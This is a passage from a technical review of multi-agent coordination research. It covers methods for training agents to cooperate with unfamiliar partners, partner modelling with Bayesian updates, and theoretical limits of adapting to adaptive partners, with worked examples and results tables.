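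[λ/(λ + 1)] R_max + [1/(λ + 1)] R_min

with its best response, where R_max is the highest score any pair can achieve and R_min is the lowest score the current agent could get with any partner. With λ = 4, for example, the partner must be good enough to reach a score four-fifths of the way from R_min to R_max.

A partner can meet this standard from the start of the game and still sabotage the agent later. For example, a robot chef in a narrow kitchen might cook well but shut down for the rest of the game if anyone comes too close. Its ideal partner keeps its distance and earns a high score. If an agent comes too close even once, the stopped robot blocks the kitchen and no partner could serve another soup. A designer might have added the shutdown for safety, but a training method that measures competence only from the opening position also rewards it, because it increases the agent's regret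 without lowering the ideal partner's score.

ROTATE therefore also measures regret and competence from states that arise during play, including those reached only through the agent's mistakes. Wang and colleagues tested this in a five-round game. Both players earn 1 point if they match on "heads" or "tails", but if either picks "sabotage", both lose 1 point and the game ends. Partners trained to maximize regret from the opening position were almost certain to choose sabotage in more than a third of the 341 possible situations, while ROTATE's partners almost never chose it. Rewarding competence from the opening position alone helped less, and even with λ = 5 the average probability of sabotage was 0.21.

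The researchers then tested the agents in Overcooked with 9 to 13 unfamiliar simulated partners per task, some trained and some hand-written. The last column gives the scores of agents whose training partners tried only to keep the agent's reward low.

| Kitchen | Fictitious Co-Play | CoMeDi | ROTATE | Worst-case partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 129 | 145 | 175 | 108 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 182 | 168 | 252 | 259 |
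| Coordination Ring | 78 | 112 | 116 | 78 |
| Forced Coordination | 83 | 104 | 107 | 36 |
| Counter Circuit | 72 | 72 | 83 | 65 |

ROTATE did best in four kitchens, although its lead over CoMeDi was small in two of them. Worst-case training did best in Asymmetric Advantages, where a cook can do the whole job alone and loses little by expecting no help from its partner. Worst-case training failed in Forced Coordination, where the worst partner gives the agent nothing to learn from. When paired with a human proxy, ROTATE was well ahead of CoMeDi in Asymmetric Advantages and about level with it elsewhere.

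### Generating new partners

A population of 96 partners is still a finite list. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, turn such a list into a continuous range with a method called GAMMA. It uses a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks trained together. The encoder compresses a recorded game into a short list of numbers, z, which may reflect the player's strategy, speed or skill. The decoder predicts the player's next action from z and the history of the game so far. Training aims to maximize

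Σₜ log p(aₜ | z, history) − β KL(q(z | game) ‖ N(0, I))

The first term rewards accurate predictions. The second, weighted by β, penalizes the encoder when its output q differs from a standard bell-shaped distribution. As a result, a value of z drawn at random from that distribution should also produce a plausible player. For each training game, the program draws a new z, and the decoder plays as the agent's partner. A value of z between those of two recorded players can produce a partner that mixes their habits.

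The recorded games can come from simulated agents, people or both. When human games are scarce, Liang and colleagues train the networks on simulated games, fine-tune them on the human games, and then draw values of z close to the human average.

They tested the agents with 80 people in Counter Circuit and in a harder version with both onions and tomatoes, where adding the wrong ingredient can spoil the dish. In the harder version, agents trained directly with a maximum-entropy population scored 64 with people, while agents trained with partners generated from that population scored 88. The version steered towards human play beat the strongest earlier method by 60% in Counter Circuit and by 43% in the harder version.

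This study also reversed one of Strouse and colleagues' results. Among the earlier methods, training with an imitation of a person scored highest in the harder kitchen, ahead of Fictitious Co-Play. The more complicated kitchen may explain the difference, as may the small set of human games in Strouse and colleagues' study.

Generated partners cannot supply a strategy that is missing from the recorded games. CoMeDi's population never used the tomatoes. Liang and colleagues explain that a cook making onion soup and a cook making tomato soup can create a mess that neither can undo, so CoMeDi tends not to include both. Mixed-play, which favours partners that can recover from each other's moves, may have excluded a real difference between cooks along with the sabotage. Partners generated from this population also ignored the tomatoes, and the agents trained with them did poorly with people.

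### One partner, many kitchens

Most of these methods need a new population for every kitchen. Carroll and colleagues had conjectured that ordinary self-play might be enough if the agent trained in many kitchens. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*. Their agent plays only with copies of itself, but the layout changes from game to game. A habit such as "walk to the third square from the left" no longer works, so the agent has to learn rules that work in many layouts.

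The first experiment used a game on a small grid with two green squares. Both players lose 1 point at every step and earn 3 at each step when they occupy different green squares. Self-play agents in a fixed layout learn rules such as "red goes up, blue goes down", which fail when a partner has learned the opposite. Fictitious Co-Play agents did better with new partners in that layout but failed when the squares moved. An agent trained on random layouts that excluded the fixed one scored 0.931 with new partners in the fixed layout, compared with 0.955 for a player that always responds perfectly. Without memory, the agent never earned a positive reward.

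For Overcooked, the researchers wrote a program that takes the walls of one of the five original kitchens and scatters pots, onions, dishes and serving hatches around them. It can produce about 10¹⁷ kitchens where agents can serve soup. Agents trained on these kitchens, but never on the five originals, had higher cross-play scores in the originals than single-kitchen agents that had practised there. In 100 other new kitchens, Fictitious Co-Play agents scored 0 every time. That score is weak evidence of how well they work with partners, since an agent that can't find its way around a kitchen will fail with any partner.

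Jha and colleagues then had 80 people play with the agents in Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. The many-kitchen agents scored higher with people than Fictitious Co-Play agents did, but lower than agents trained by E3T, a method in which the agent practises in the test kitchen with a partner whose actions are partly random. Still, people rated the many-kitchen agents as more adaptive and less frustrating, and collided with them less often than with any other agent. Jha and colleagues suggest that adapting so readily may lower the score when the person's plan is poor.

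The conjecture therefore holds up fairly well in Overcooked, where competent players can often see what needs doing. It is less clear that varied layouts prevent clashing conventions. The agents trained in many kitchens that Zhang and colleagues compared in Counter Circuit also differed from one another in Coordination Ring. Some tended to go up when holding an onion at the bottom left, starting a clockwise circuit, while others tended to go right, starting an anticlockwise one.

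### Varying partners and kitchens together

Jha and colleagues tried to combine the two kinds of variety by adding E3T's random partner to many-kitchen training. Cross-play scores in the five original kitchens fell from about 131 to 28. They attribute the drop to the extra noise, which probably required larger networks and longer training.

Zhang and colleagues revisited the idea with a method closer to Fictitious Co-Play. They trained each member of the partner population by self-play across many kitchens and kept copies from early, middle and late in training. Then they trained a new agent with six of these partners and their copies, again across many kitchens. The agent also learned to predict the next state of the game, which requires some expectation of what the partner will do.

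They first tested it in a grid version of the dinner game, a foraging game with two goals where both players must reach the same goal and stay there. All the methods did well with familiar partners in familiar layouts. When the goals moved, agents trained by self-play or Fictitious Co-Play in fixed layouts failed. Jha and colleagues' method could handle new layouts but scored lower with new partners, and when both were new it scored about half as much as the combined method. Practice in many layouts had taught its agents to find the goals but not to agree on one with a new partner.

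In Overcooked, 73 people played one 200-timestep game with each of six kinds of agent, in either the Coordination Ring or the Counter Circuit kitchen. In both kitchens, the combined method scored significantly higher than Fictitious Co-Play, maximum-entropy training, CoMeDi, Jha and colleagues' method, and PACE, which rewards an agent for identifying its partner. People also rated it the most adaptive, the least frustrating and the least likely to get in their way. It had not trained in either kitchen, whereas four of the other methods had trained in the one where they were tested.

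The partners alone do not account for this success, because cross-play scores fell when Zhang and colleagues removed the prediction task. The population also did not stand out for varied behaviour. It averaged 0.30 on the measure D, compared with 0.31 for Fictitious Co-Play, 0.34 for maximum-entropy training and 0.43 for CoMeDi. A population can also have a high average and still contain near-duplicates. In Forced Coordination, two members of the maximum-entropy population differed by only 0.005.

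### What a good average cannot promise

An agent can get a high average score by ignoring rare partners. Suppose nine of the ten partners in a population always pull lever 3 and the other always pulls lever 7. In a single round, the policy with the best average always pulls lever 3. It scores 0.9 on average, but zero with the partner who pulls lever 7 or with a newcomer who pulls lever 5.

How far an agent's average score can fall with new partners depends on how much they differ from its training partners. Let P be the distribution of training partners, Q the distribution of real ones, and M the highest possible score, with 0 the lowest. The average score with real partners can fall below the training average by at most M × d(P, Q), where d is the share of probability that would have to move to turn P into Q. If M is 200 and a tenth of the probability has to move, the average falls by at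 most 20 points, though the agent may still score 0 with the partners it never practised with. If no real partner behaves exactly like a training partner, d is 1 and the limit no longer rules out an average of 0. The agent may still do well with people who resemble its training partners, but only a test can show whether they are similar enough.

In Wang and colleagues' Overcooked tests, ROTATE agents earned between 34% and 56% of the estimated best possible score with their most difficult partner, depending on the kitchen, and Fictitious Co-Play agents earned between 22% and 40%. The tests included about a dozen partners, and agents could score lower with others.

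Better training would not always close such gaps, because some partners need opposite responses. In another of Wang and colleagues' examples, two players each grab one of two objects at the same time and succeed only if they take different ones. One partner always takes the first object, and another always takes the second. If the agent takes the second object with probability q, it succeeds with probability q with the first partner and 1 − q with the second, so it must fail at least half the time with one of them. If the same pair plays again, the agent can succeed every time, because it has seen which object its partner takes.

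## How can an agent predict what its partner will do next?

If a partner always takes the first object, an agent that has seen it do so can take the second one next time. Most partners are less regular. A cook may use one pot on most trips and the other occasionally, so the agent needs a partner model, which is an estimate of its partner's future actions, goals or abilities. It also needs to decide when that estimate is good enough to act on.

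### Choosing among known types

Suppose a kitchen has an upper and a lower pot, and the agent knows that its partner is one of two types. Type A uses the upper pot with probability 0.8 and type B with probability 0.3, and the agent considers the two types equally likely. It can follow a plan that fits type A, which scores 10 if the partner is type A and 0 otherwise, or it can work alone and always score 6. If the agent gives type A probability b, the plan scores 10b on average, so the agent should follow it once b exceeds 0.6.

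Bayes' rule turns each choice the agent sees into a new belief. It multiplies the old belief in each type by the probability that this type would have made that choice, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. After one trip to the upper pot, the belief in type A is

(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.73

| Partner's choices so far | Belief in type A | Average reward from fitting in | Better choice |
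|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 5.0 | Work alone |
| Upper | 0.73 | 7.3 | Fit in |
| Upper, upper | 0.88 | 8.8 | Fit in |
| Upper, upper, lower | 0.67 | 6.7 | Fit in |

The partner's trip to the lower pot weakens the agent's belief, but not enough to change the agent's decision. If that trip had come second, the belief would have dropped to 0.43 and the agent would have gone back to working alone until the partner chose the upper pot again, which would have raised the belief to the same 0.67.

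Observing a partner helps even when it leaves the agent unsure of the partner's type. An agent that sees one of its partner's choices before committing earns 6.7 on average, compared with 6 for always working alone. Seeing three raises the average to 7.1, and knowing the partner's type for certain would raise it to 8.

Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues, in *Making Friends on the Fly*, applied this kind of reasoning to larger games with a method called PLASTIC. One version, PLASTIC-Model, keeps a model of each known type of partner. To choose a move, it simulates many continuations, each with a model drawn at random according to the agent's current beliefs. The other version, PLASTIC-Policy, stores a policy for each past team and uses the one for the team its new partners most resemble. Barrett and Stone developed it for simulated football, where planning every move during play would take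 too much computation.

In a test of PLASTIC-Model, the agent took the place of one of four predators trying to trap one prey on a 20 × 20 grid. With one hand-written type of partner whose behaviour the agent knew, the group averaged 15.07 captures in 500 steps, compared with 6.12 when the agent behaved like its partners.

A harder test used predators that students had programmed for a class. The agent had only the four hand-written models, none of which described these partners correctly, but the group still made 13.36 captures. When the agent copied the students' own program, which required perfect knowledge of the partners, the group made only 9.97, because the agent also copied their weaknesses. The agent needed only a rough idea of where the others were heading to plan better moves than theirs.

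Rough models cause trouble for Bayes' rule, however. If a model gives an action zero probability and the partner takes it once, the belief in that model drops to zero permanently. Barrett and colleagues therefore used a gentler update:

new weight ∝ [1 − η(1 − P(action | type))] × old weight, with η no greater than 0.5

A single surprise now removes at most half of a model's weight before rescaling. In the two-pot example with η = 0.5, the agent's belief in type A goes to 0.58, then 0.66, then back to 0.58, so the agent adapts to its partner only after the second upper choice and stops adapting after the lower one.

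The gentler rule can also favour an overconfident model. Suppose a partner uses the upper pot 70% of the time, and the agent compares the correct model with one that always predicts the upper pot. After seven upper choices and three lower ones, the correct model keeps 0.088 of its original weight and the overconfident model keeps 0.125. The rule may therefore fail to converge to the true model when the partner acts partly at random, although Barrett and colleagues write that convergence is guaranteed if the true model is in the set.

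The models can be learned from recorded play instead of written by hand. The researchers also recorded 50,000 steps of play from each student team and trained decision trees to predict its moves. With models of 28 teams, the agent still did better than copying when it joined a 29th team it had never seen. It could also combine the old records with a short sample of the new team's play, and ten steps were enough to produce a useful model.

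### Inferring goals from actions

A library of types works only if someone has written or recorded partners like the new one. Inverse planning needs no such library. Ordinary planning starts with a goal and works out which actions serve it. Inverse planning starts with an action and asks which goals would have made it sensible. A common version assumes that the probability of action a in state s, for a partner with goal g, is

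P(a | s, g) ∝ exp(β Q_g(s, a))

Here Q_g(s, a) measures how well action a serves goal g in state s, and β measures how reliably the partner picks good actions. At β = 0 the partner acts randomly, and when β is large it almost always picks the best action.

Suppose the lettuce is to a cook's left and the tomato is to the right, and a step towards the vegetable the cook wants is worth 2 more than a step away from it. With β = 1.3, the cook steps the right way with probability 0.93. If the cook's partner initially thinks the two vegetables are equally likely, seeing one step to the left raises its probability that the cook wants the lettuce from 0.5 to 0.93. With β = 0.1, that probability would rise only to 0.55. If both vegetables were on the left, the partner would learn nothing from the step about which one the cook wanted.

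Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) built a cooking agent on this principle in *Too many cooks* and called the method Bayesian Delegation. The agent considers every way of assigning the cooks to the available jobs, such as chopping a tomato or plating a salad, including putting both cooks on one job. It initially considers assignments more likely if the cooks could finish them quickly, then updates its beliefs at each step by inverse planning. They used β = 1.3, as reported in the paper's 2021 book-chapter version.

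The agent acts on the most likely assignment. If the cooks have separate jobs, it plans its route around the movements it expects from its partner. If they share a job, it works out what a single controller would have both cooks do and carries out its own part.

Wang and colleagues compared this agent with simpler versions in nine combinations of kitchen and recipe. The table gives the average number of steps needed to finish, with a limit of 100. A "strict divider" never works on the same job as its partner, and a "greedy" agent picks the quickest job without considering its partner.

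| Agent | With a copy of itself | With a strict divider | With a greedy partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | 35.3 | 59.1 | 58.9 |
| Same, but all assignments start equally likely | 50.4 | 59.9 | 60.7 |
| Same, but beliefs never change | 37.6 | 60.4 | 63.3 |
| Strict divider | 71.6 | 71.6 | 70.6 |
| Greedy | 71.1 | 70.6 | 71.1 |

Watching the partner contributed much less to the method's advantage than sensible starting beliefs and the ability to share a job. An agent that never updated its beliefs took only 2.3 more steps than one that did when paired with a copy of itself, and between 1.3 and 4.4 more with the two simpler partners.

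Updating mattered most when a counter completely divided the kitchen and the recipe was a salad. The cooks could assemble the salad in three orders, and neither could finish it alone. Agents with fixed beliefs often got stuck, one holding a plate and the other lettuce, because neither put its item down for the other to pick up. Agents that updated their beliefs could give way and settle on an order.

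The researchers also asked 45 people to watch six short scenes of two cooks and judge which job each was doing. Bayesian Delegation's inferences matched these judgments better than those of any simpler version. This is evidence that the method infers what cooks are doing somewhat as people do. Because the participants only watched, it isn't evidence that people would cook well with it.

A partner's actions depend on both what it wants and what it can do. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska et al., 2026) gives the example of a person who leaves a bulky object for a household robot to carry. The person may prefer other work or be unable to lift the object. If they can't lift it, the robot should plan differently in every later task too. The paper's method tries out possible sets of abilities for the partner, simulates the best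 joint plan under each, and favours the sets whose plans resemble what happened.

Estimating a player's abilities by comparing their play with the single best plan worked less well with people. In 225 recorded Overcooked games from 15 participants, people often departed from that plan, so an inefficient route could be mistaken for an inability. Comparing their play with a range of plausible plans gave substantially better estimates.

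### Learned summaries of a partner's history

Both approaches start from a written or recorded list of types, goals or abilities. A neural network can instead learn its own summary of how partners differ. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called TALENTS. Like GAMMA, TALENTS compresses recorded play with a variational autoencoder. It then sorts the compressed games into clusters that represent strategies, and trains an agent with partners generated from every cluster. During training, the agent is given its partner's cluster.

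With a new partner, the agent has to work out the cluster for itself. It gives each of the K clusters a weight w and updates the weights after every action in two steps:

1. Multiply each weight by pᵞ, where p is the probability that this cluster gave to the partner's action and γ controls the speed of learning, then rescale the weights to add up to 1.
2. Replace each weight w with (1 − α)w + α/K, where α is a small number.

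With γ = 1, the first step is Bayes' rule. The second step keeps every weight above zero, so the agent can change its mind if the partner changes strategy. Suppose an agent in the two-pot example is 99.9% sure of type A when the partner starts using only the lower pot. Under Bayes' rule alone, the agent's belief in type A drops below 0.6 only after the partner uses the lower pot six times in a row. With α = 0.1, the belief can never exceed 0.95, and two times are enough. But a type A partner uses the lower pot twice in a row 4% of the time, so the agent will sometimes react to a change that hasn't happened.

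Li and colleagues tested this by replacing the partner with a different one halfway through a game. Without the second step, the agent kept relying on its initial estimate of the partner and earned noticeably less in the second half. They also argue that the update helps the agent handle unfamiliar strategies, since it should do no worse than the best response to the most similar strategy it knows. But the mathematical guarantee for this kind of update limits prediction errors, and a small error can still greatly reduce the agent's reward.

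Li and colleagues tested TALENTS in a demanding version of Overcooked, with two recipes, orders that expire and food that can burn. With 12 unfamiliar simulated partners, TALENTS scored highest in three of four kitchens. In the fourth, Forced Coordination, it averaged 28, while GAMMA averaged 41 and an agent trained on a population without strategy clusters averaged 70. Li and colleagues suggest that preparing for many kinds of partner is less useful when the kitchen determines each cook's role.

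In a test with people, TALENTS scored significantly higher than both these agents, and people found it more fluent and trustworthy than the population-trained one. The study collected data from 119 people but excluded those who were inactive or failed attention checks, leaving about 86, judging by the degrees of freedom in the test on scores, F(2, 166) = 5.76.

### Predicting the next state

An agent can also learn about its partner without sorting partners into groups. The agent that Zhang and colleagues trained on varied partners and kitchens compresses everything it has seen into a set of numbers, z, and uses z to choose its actions. Its next-state prediction task was to make this quantity small during training:

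−log p(next state | z, the agent's own action)

A good prediction requires z to contain information about the partner, so the researchers looked inside z to see what the agent had learned.

They trained a simple classifier to guess from z whether a simulated partner came from the early, middle or late part of its training. The guesses were better than chance and improved as the game went on. The same test did not show this for an agent trained only with copies of itself in many kitchens. When they applied the classifier to games with people, the people it rated as most skilled also reported the most experience with Overcooked, although the relationship was loose.

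One example suggests that the information in z affects what the agent does. In Coordination Ring, the agent was holding an onion near a pot. It tended to put the onion in that pot when its partner was well trained, apparently expecting the partner to bring another, but with a poorly trained partner it tended to carry the onion to the upper pot, where it would complete a soup.

The agent also predicted people's movements better than chance, and its predictions were more accurate in games with higher scores. This does not show that better prediction caused the higher scores, since skilled players may be easier to predict. Zhang and colleagues add that z captures broad skill more than a particular partner's intentions. It may help the agent judge how much to rely on a partner without helping it predict where that partner will move next.

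Prediction is harder when the partner is out of sight. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to estimate where an unseen partner is, what it will do in the next few steps and how it tends to behave over a longer period. If the partner disappeared three steps ago, it can't be more than three squares from where the agent last saw it. Recordings of the partner's true position and actions supplied the correct answers during training, but in play the agent had only its own observations.

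With 12 unfamiliar simulated partners in a burrito-making game, the agent scored 249, 126 and 78 in three kitchens, while the best of six other methods scored 166, 77 and 62. In another kitchen, Forced Coordination, the agent scored 25 and the best other method scored 24, a difference well within the margin of error. Knowing more about a partner again made little difference where the kitchen left few choices about who should do what.

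### Planning that stays close to human play

An agent can use records of human play to predict a human partner's moves. Carroll and colleagues trained their human-aware learner with a model that imitates a person, but such a model is least reliable in situations that people rarely reach. An agent that maximizes its score with the model may choose strange moves because the model responds to them better than a person would.

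Human-regularized planning discourages such moves by penalizing departures from human habits. Let τ(a) be the probability that a person would take action a, and Q(a) the average score the agent expects after taking it. The agent chooses its policy π to maximize

Σₐ π(a) Q(a) − λ Σₐ π(a) log [π(a)/τ(a)]

The second sum is zero when π matches human play and increases as they diverge. The best policy has a simple form:

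π(a) ∝ τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ)

Suppose that in some Hanabi position people give a hint 90% of the time and discard 10%, but the agent estimates that discarding would earn two more points than hinting. The agent discards 15% of the time with λ = 4, 45% with λ = 1, and nearly always with λ = 0.2. An action that people never take has τ(a) = 0, so the agent never takes it either, however high its estimated score.

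This restriction suits a human partner because it keeps the agent in situations where its predictions rest on real examples, and keeps its moves understandable to someone who expects ordinary play. A secret colour code might earn a high score with a copy of the agent, but a model of human play would give those hints a low probability, so the penalty would discourage them.

Researchers developed this approach for Diplomacy. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) extends it to Hanabi with piKL3, a method that keeps imitation, search and reinforcement learning close to a policy learned from human games. In two large experiments with people, piKL3 did better than an ordinary best response to an imitation of human play. The method needs a large collection of human games, and it pulls the agent towards typical play even when its partner plays unusually. The paper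 suggests adjusting the human model to each player over repeated games.

### Wrong types and missing evidence

Bayes' rule compares the types on the agent's list only with one another, so the agent can become certain of a type that fits its partner badly. Suppose a partner in the two-pot kitchen uses both pots equally often. After 100 choices, 50 of each, the agent is more than 99.99% sure that this partner is type B. But a real type B would use the upper pot about 30 times, and 50 is more than four standard deviations above that. An agent could detect this mismatch by also checking how well the most probable type fits the partner's choices.

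This check would not catch every mistake. Another partner might use the upper pot as often as type A but expect the agent to fetch dishes instead of onions. The agent would correctly predict which pot this partner uses, follow the plan for type A, and earn nothing. *Learning to Cooperate with Completely Unknown Teammates* (2022) reports that PLASTIC-Policy and similar methods adapt poorly when a new team is very different from those in the library.

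Even if the agent's list of partner types includes the right one, the evidence may come too late. A cook who always goes clockwise round a ring and one who always goes anticlockwise behave identically while they wait at a pot. The agent can tell them apart only when the cook sets off, and by then the agent may already be in the way. In a game with a single simultaneous move, the agent gets no evidence before it acts.

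### Predicting well and using predictions well

A prediction increases reward only if it leads to a better action. In the two-pot example, raising the belief in type A from 0.7 to 0.99 doesn't change the agent's action, because it would fit in either way. An accurate prediction also doesn't help an agent that has never learned the right response to the predicted behavior.

An agent can also choose a poor action even when its estimate is sound. PLASTIC-Policy, Bayesian Delegation and TALENTS all act on only the most likely type, assignment or strategy. If an agent believed its partner was type A with probability 0.55, this rule would make it fit in and earn an average of 5.5, although it would earn 6 by working alone. PLASTIC-Model is less prone to this error because its simulations include the less likely types in proportion to their probability.

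Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026), in *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, separated knowledge about a partner from explicit prediction. Two agents in a simulated house, a robot and a simulated human, did shared chores such as moving plates to the kitchen. The same language model controlled both, but each agent made its own decisions and they could not exchange messages. The researchers switched three features on and off in every combination:

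- Observing: an agent sees what its partner is doing when they are in the same room.
- Sharing: agents in the same room pool what they know about where objects are.
- Predicting: before choosing its own action, an agent must name its partner's next action.

They ran each combination on 1,000 tasks with four language models, none of them among the strongest available in 2026. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed without and with prediction.

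| Information available | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 60.9 → 55.0 | 76.0 → 72.9 | 80.4 → 76.0 | 82.3 → 75.2 |
| Sharing | 54.3 → 56.2 | 76.9 → 72.1 | 79.9 → 75.8 | 82.2 → 75.6 |
| Observing | 58.8 → 56.6 | 76.2 → 72.5 | 81.2 → 79.1 | 83.6 → 78.4 |
| Both | 62.3 → 57.2 | 77.5 → 72.8 | 81.1 → 78.6 | 82.4 → 80.0 |

Prediction lowered the success rate in 15 of 16 comparisons. Observing the partner had little effect on success but reduced wasted effort for every model; DeepSeek's share of wasted effort fell from 38% to 28%. Sharing knowledge about objects shortened tasks by about a quarter for Gemini and DeepSeek.

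The predictions were mostly wrong, so this experiment leaves open whether accurate predictions would be useful. When the researchers counted only the partner's next action as correct, the best model got even the general type of action, such as "pick up" or "go to", right only about a third of the time. Scores were higher when they also accepted the action already under way, but that gave models credit for recognizing what the partner was doing, not only for anticipating what came next. The two Llama models were wrong more than half the time even when they could see the whole house.

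Szlatincsán and colleagues suspect that agents committed themselves too early. An agent that expects its partner to fetch a plate may leave it, and if the partner does something else, nobody fetches the plate. Unnecessary effort fell in 11 of the 16 comparisons, so duplicated work was not the main problem. The prediction instructions also made the prompt longer and described the partner's possible actions, so some of the harm may have come from the extra text.

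With DeepSeek, more information improved the robot's predictions and reduced the harm. Its accuracy on the type of action, under the more generous scoring, rose from 28% with neither feature to 49% with both, while the loss in success shrank from 7.1 points to 2.4. Gemini followed this pattern loosely, and the Llama models did not. In the two-pot example, acting on a prediction is worthwhile only above 60% confidence, so an agent whose predictions are right a third of the time would do better to ignore them.

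A game with partly conflicting interests gave a similar result. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had language models play a pedestrian or a driver who wants to cross first without a collision. Asking a model to infer the other player's intent before acting did not significantly reduce the estimated risk of collision. Instructions based on how people settle who goes first worked better, and they covered both how to predict the other player's actions and how to respond. For example, the player with the better position and speed should usually keep priority, and the other should yield early enough for both to see how the encounter will end.

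## Can an agent adapt to, or lead, a partner who is also adapting?

An agent that learns about its partner usually assumes the partner's habits are fixed and can be learned by watching. But the partner may be adaptive, meaning that its behaviour changes in response to the agent's past behaviour. For example, people who played Overcooked with rigid self-play agents learned to step out of the agents' way.

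Adaptive partners undermine the usual way of learning by trial and error, which is to try each option for a while, compare the average rewards and keep the best option. That method works when an option's rewards don't depend on what the agent tried before. With an adaptive partner, trying one option can change the rewards of all the others.

### A partner who does not forgive

*On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) illustrates the problem with a small repeated game. In each round, Alice picks a row while Bob picks a column, and the pair earns the number in that cell.

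| | Bob picks column 1 | Bob picks column 2 | Bob picks column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice picks row 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Alice picks row 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Alice knows the table but not Bob's policy, which is either φ₁ or φ₂. Under φ₁, Bob picks column 1 as long as Alice picks row 1, but if she ever picks row 2, he picks column 3 in every later round. Under φ₂, he picks column 2 as long as she picks row 2, and switches permanently to column 3 if she ever picks row 1. Game theorists call such policies grim triggers.

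Alice can earn 2 per round with φ₁ by always picking row 1, and 2 per round with φ₂ by always picking row 2. No policy earns 2 with both, because her first pick sets off the trigger in one of them, and after that she can earn only 1 per round with that partner. The best she can do is toss a coin before the first round and stick to the result. She then has an equal chance of averaging 2 or 1, so her expected average is 1.5 with either φ₁ or φ₂.

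Loftin and Oliehoek measure this loss by adaptive regret:

R(π, φ) = maxₑ V(e, φ) − V(π, φ)

Here V is the long-run average reward, π is Alice's policy, φ is Bob's, and e ranges over a list of simple alternatives, in this case "always row 1" and "always row 2". The coin toss has a regret of ½ with either Bob.

A more common measure, external regret, compares Alice's reward with what she would have earned by always playing the same row against the moves Bob actually made. Once she has set off the trigger, Bob always picks column 3, where both rows give her a reward of 1, so her external regret is close to zero. By that measure she has almost no room to improve, although she is earning half of what she could have.

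Few cooperative partners would punish one mistake forever. But if the agent did something unexpected at the start, a partner might permanently fall back on a safe routine, which would have the same result.

### Partners who forgive slowly

Learning becomes possible again if Bob forgives within a fixed time. Loftin and Oliehoek call a partner flexible if Alice can judge any option on her list by following it for a set number of rounds, whatever she did before. A partner who remembers only her last ten moves is flexible. With flexible partners, existing algorithms guarantee that Alice's regret disappears in the long run. They test each option for longer and longer periods, until the periods are long enough for Alice to judge it.

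Many sensible learners are not flexible. In fictitious play, a classic learning rule, a player counts all the partner's past actions and plays the best response to their frequencies. Suppose Bob learns this way and Alice has picked row 1 for 100 rounds. If she now tests row 2, Bob will keep picking column 1 until row 2 has caught up in his count, so she will earn nothing for about 100 rounds. After 10,000 rounds of row 1, he would take about 10,000 rounds to switch. Alice would earn 2 per round from then on, but no fixed test length is always long enough for her to discover this.

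Loftin and Oliehoek therefore consider a weaker assumption. A partner is open-ended if Alice can commit to any option on her list, at any time, and get the same long-run average as if she had chosen it from the start. Fictitious play meets this condition for fixed actions in common-payoff games, while grim triggers do not. The paper's main theorem is that even this much forgiveness is not enough. For any N ≥ 3, there is a game with N actions per player in which, for every learning algorithm 𝒜 and every δ between 0 and (N − 2)/N, some open-ended partner φ gives

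R(𝒜, φ) ≥ ½ [(N − 2)/N − δ]²

For any learning method Alice uses, there is a forgiving partner with whom she will score less in the long run than if she had chosen the right action at the start and kept playing it. When δ, a small allowance needed for the proof, is close to zero, she loses at least about 0.06 per round with three actions, 0.32 with ten and 0.48 with a hundred, in a game where a perfect round scores 1.

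The game is the earlier one with N identical levers. The proof constructs Bob's policy to suit Alice's way of learning:

- If Alice eventually settles on one lever, Bob pulls levers at random until she has almost certainly settled. From then on, he pulls one particular lever whenever she pulled it in the previous round, and otherwise keeps choosing at random. He picks the lever she was least likely to settle on, so she usually earns only about 1/N.
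- If Alice never stops exploring, Bob works out how long she is likely to stay with her current lever. He pulls at random for that long and only then starts to match her, by which time she has nearly always moved on. If she had stayed with any lever, she would have earned 1 in every later round.

Alice could also mix the two, for example by tossing a coin at the start to decide whether she ever settles. Combining the two constructions covers this case and gives the weaker bound in the theorem.

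These Bobs are unusual partners because they know Alice's algorithm in detail and use that knowledge to keep both players' rewards low. So although the theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every forgiving partner, Alice may still do well with the partners she is likely to meet. When her algorithm mixes settling and exploring, there may be no computer program that can play Bob's part. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether some computable algorithm could succeed with every computable open-ended partner.

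Loftin and Oliehoek suggest considering only partners who have a reason to adapt. If Bob is certain that Alice will always pick row 1, a grim trigger is pointless, because "always pick column 1" earns just as much and is simpler. If he thinks she is equally likely to stick to either row, he has a reason to adapt. Another option is to limit how many steps ahead the players can reason about each other, as in level-k models. They did not have a learning algorithm with guarantees under either assumption.

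In practice, agents can fail to adapt even to a partner who isn't adapting. Jing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, tested neural networks meant to adapt by reading the record of recent play, without further training. The networks played OvercookedV2 with unfamiliar partners whose policies never changed. They often scored below simple random baselines and showed no clear improvement as the record grew. Agents that fail this test are unlikely to coordinate well with a partner who is also adapting.

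### Beliefs that contain the truth

An earlier theorem on rational learning is more encouraging. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, studied infinitely repeated games in which each player starts with beliefs about the others' strategies, updates them by Bayes' rule and plays a best response. If the beliefs are compatible with the strategies the players use, their predictions become accurate in the long run and play approaches a Nash equilibrium. The players don't need to know each other's rewards.

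Informally, the theorem requires each player's initial beliefs to give some positive probability, a "grain of truth", to the strategy the other is actually using. Loftin and Oliehoek point out that this requirement is circular. Alice's beliefs must include Bob's real strategy, but his strategy depends on his beliefs about her, and those must include her real strategy, which depends on her beliefs about him.

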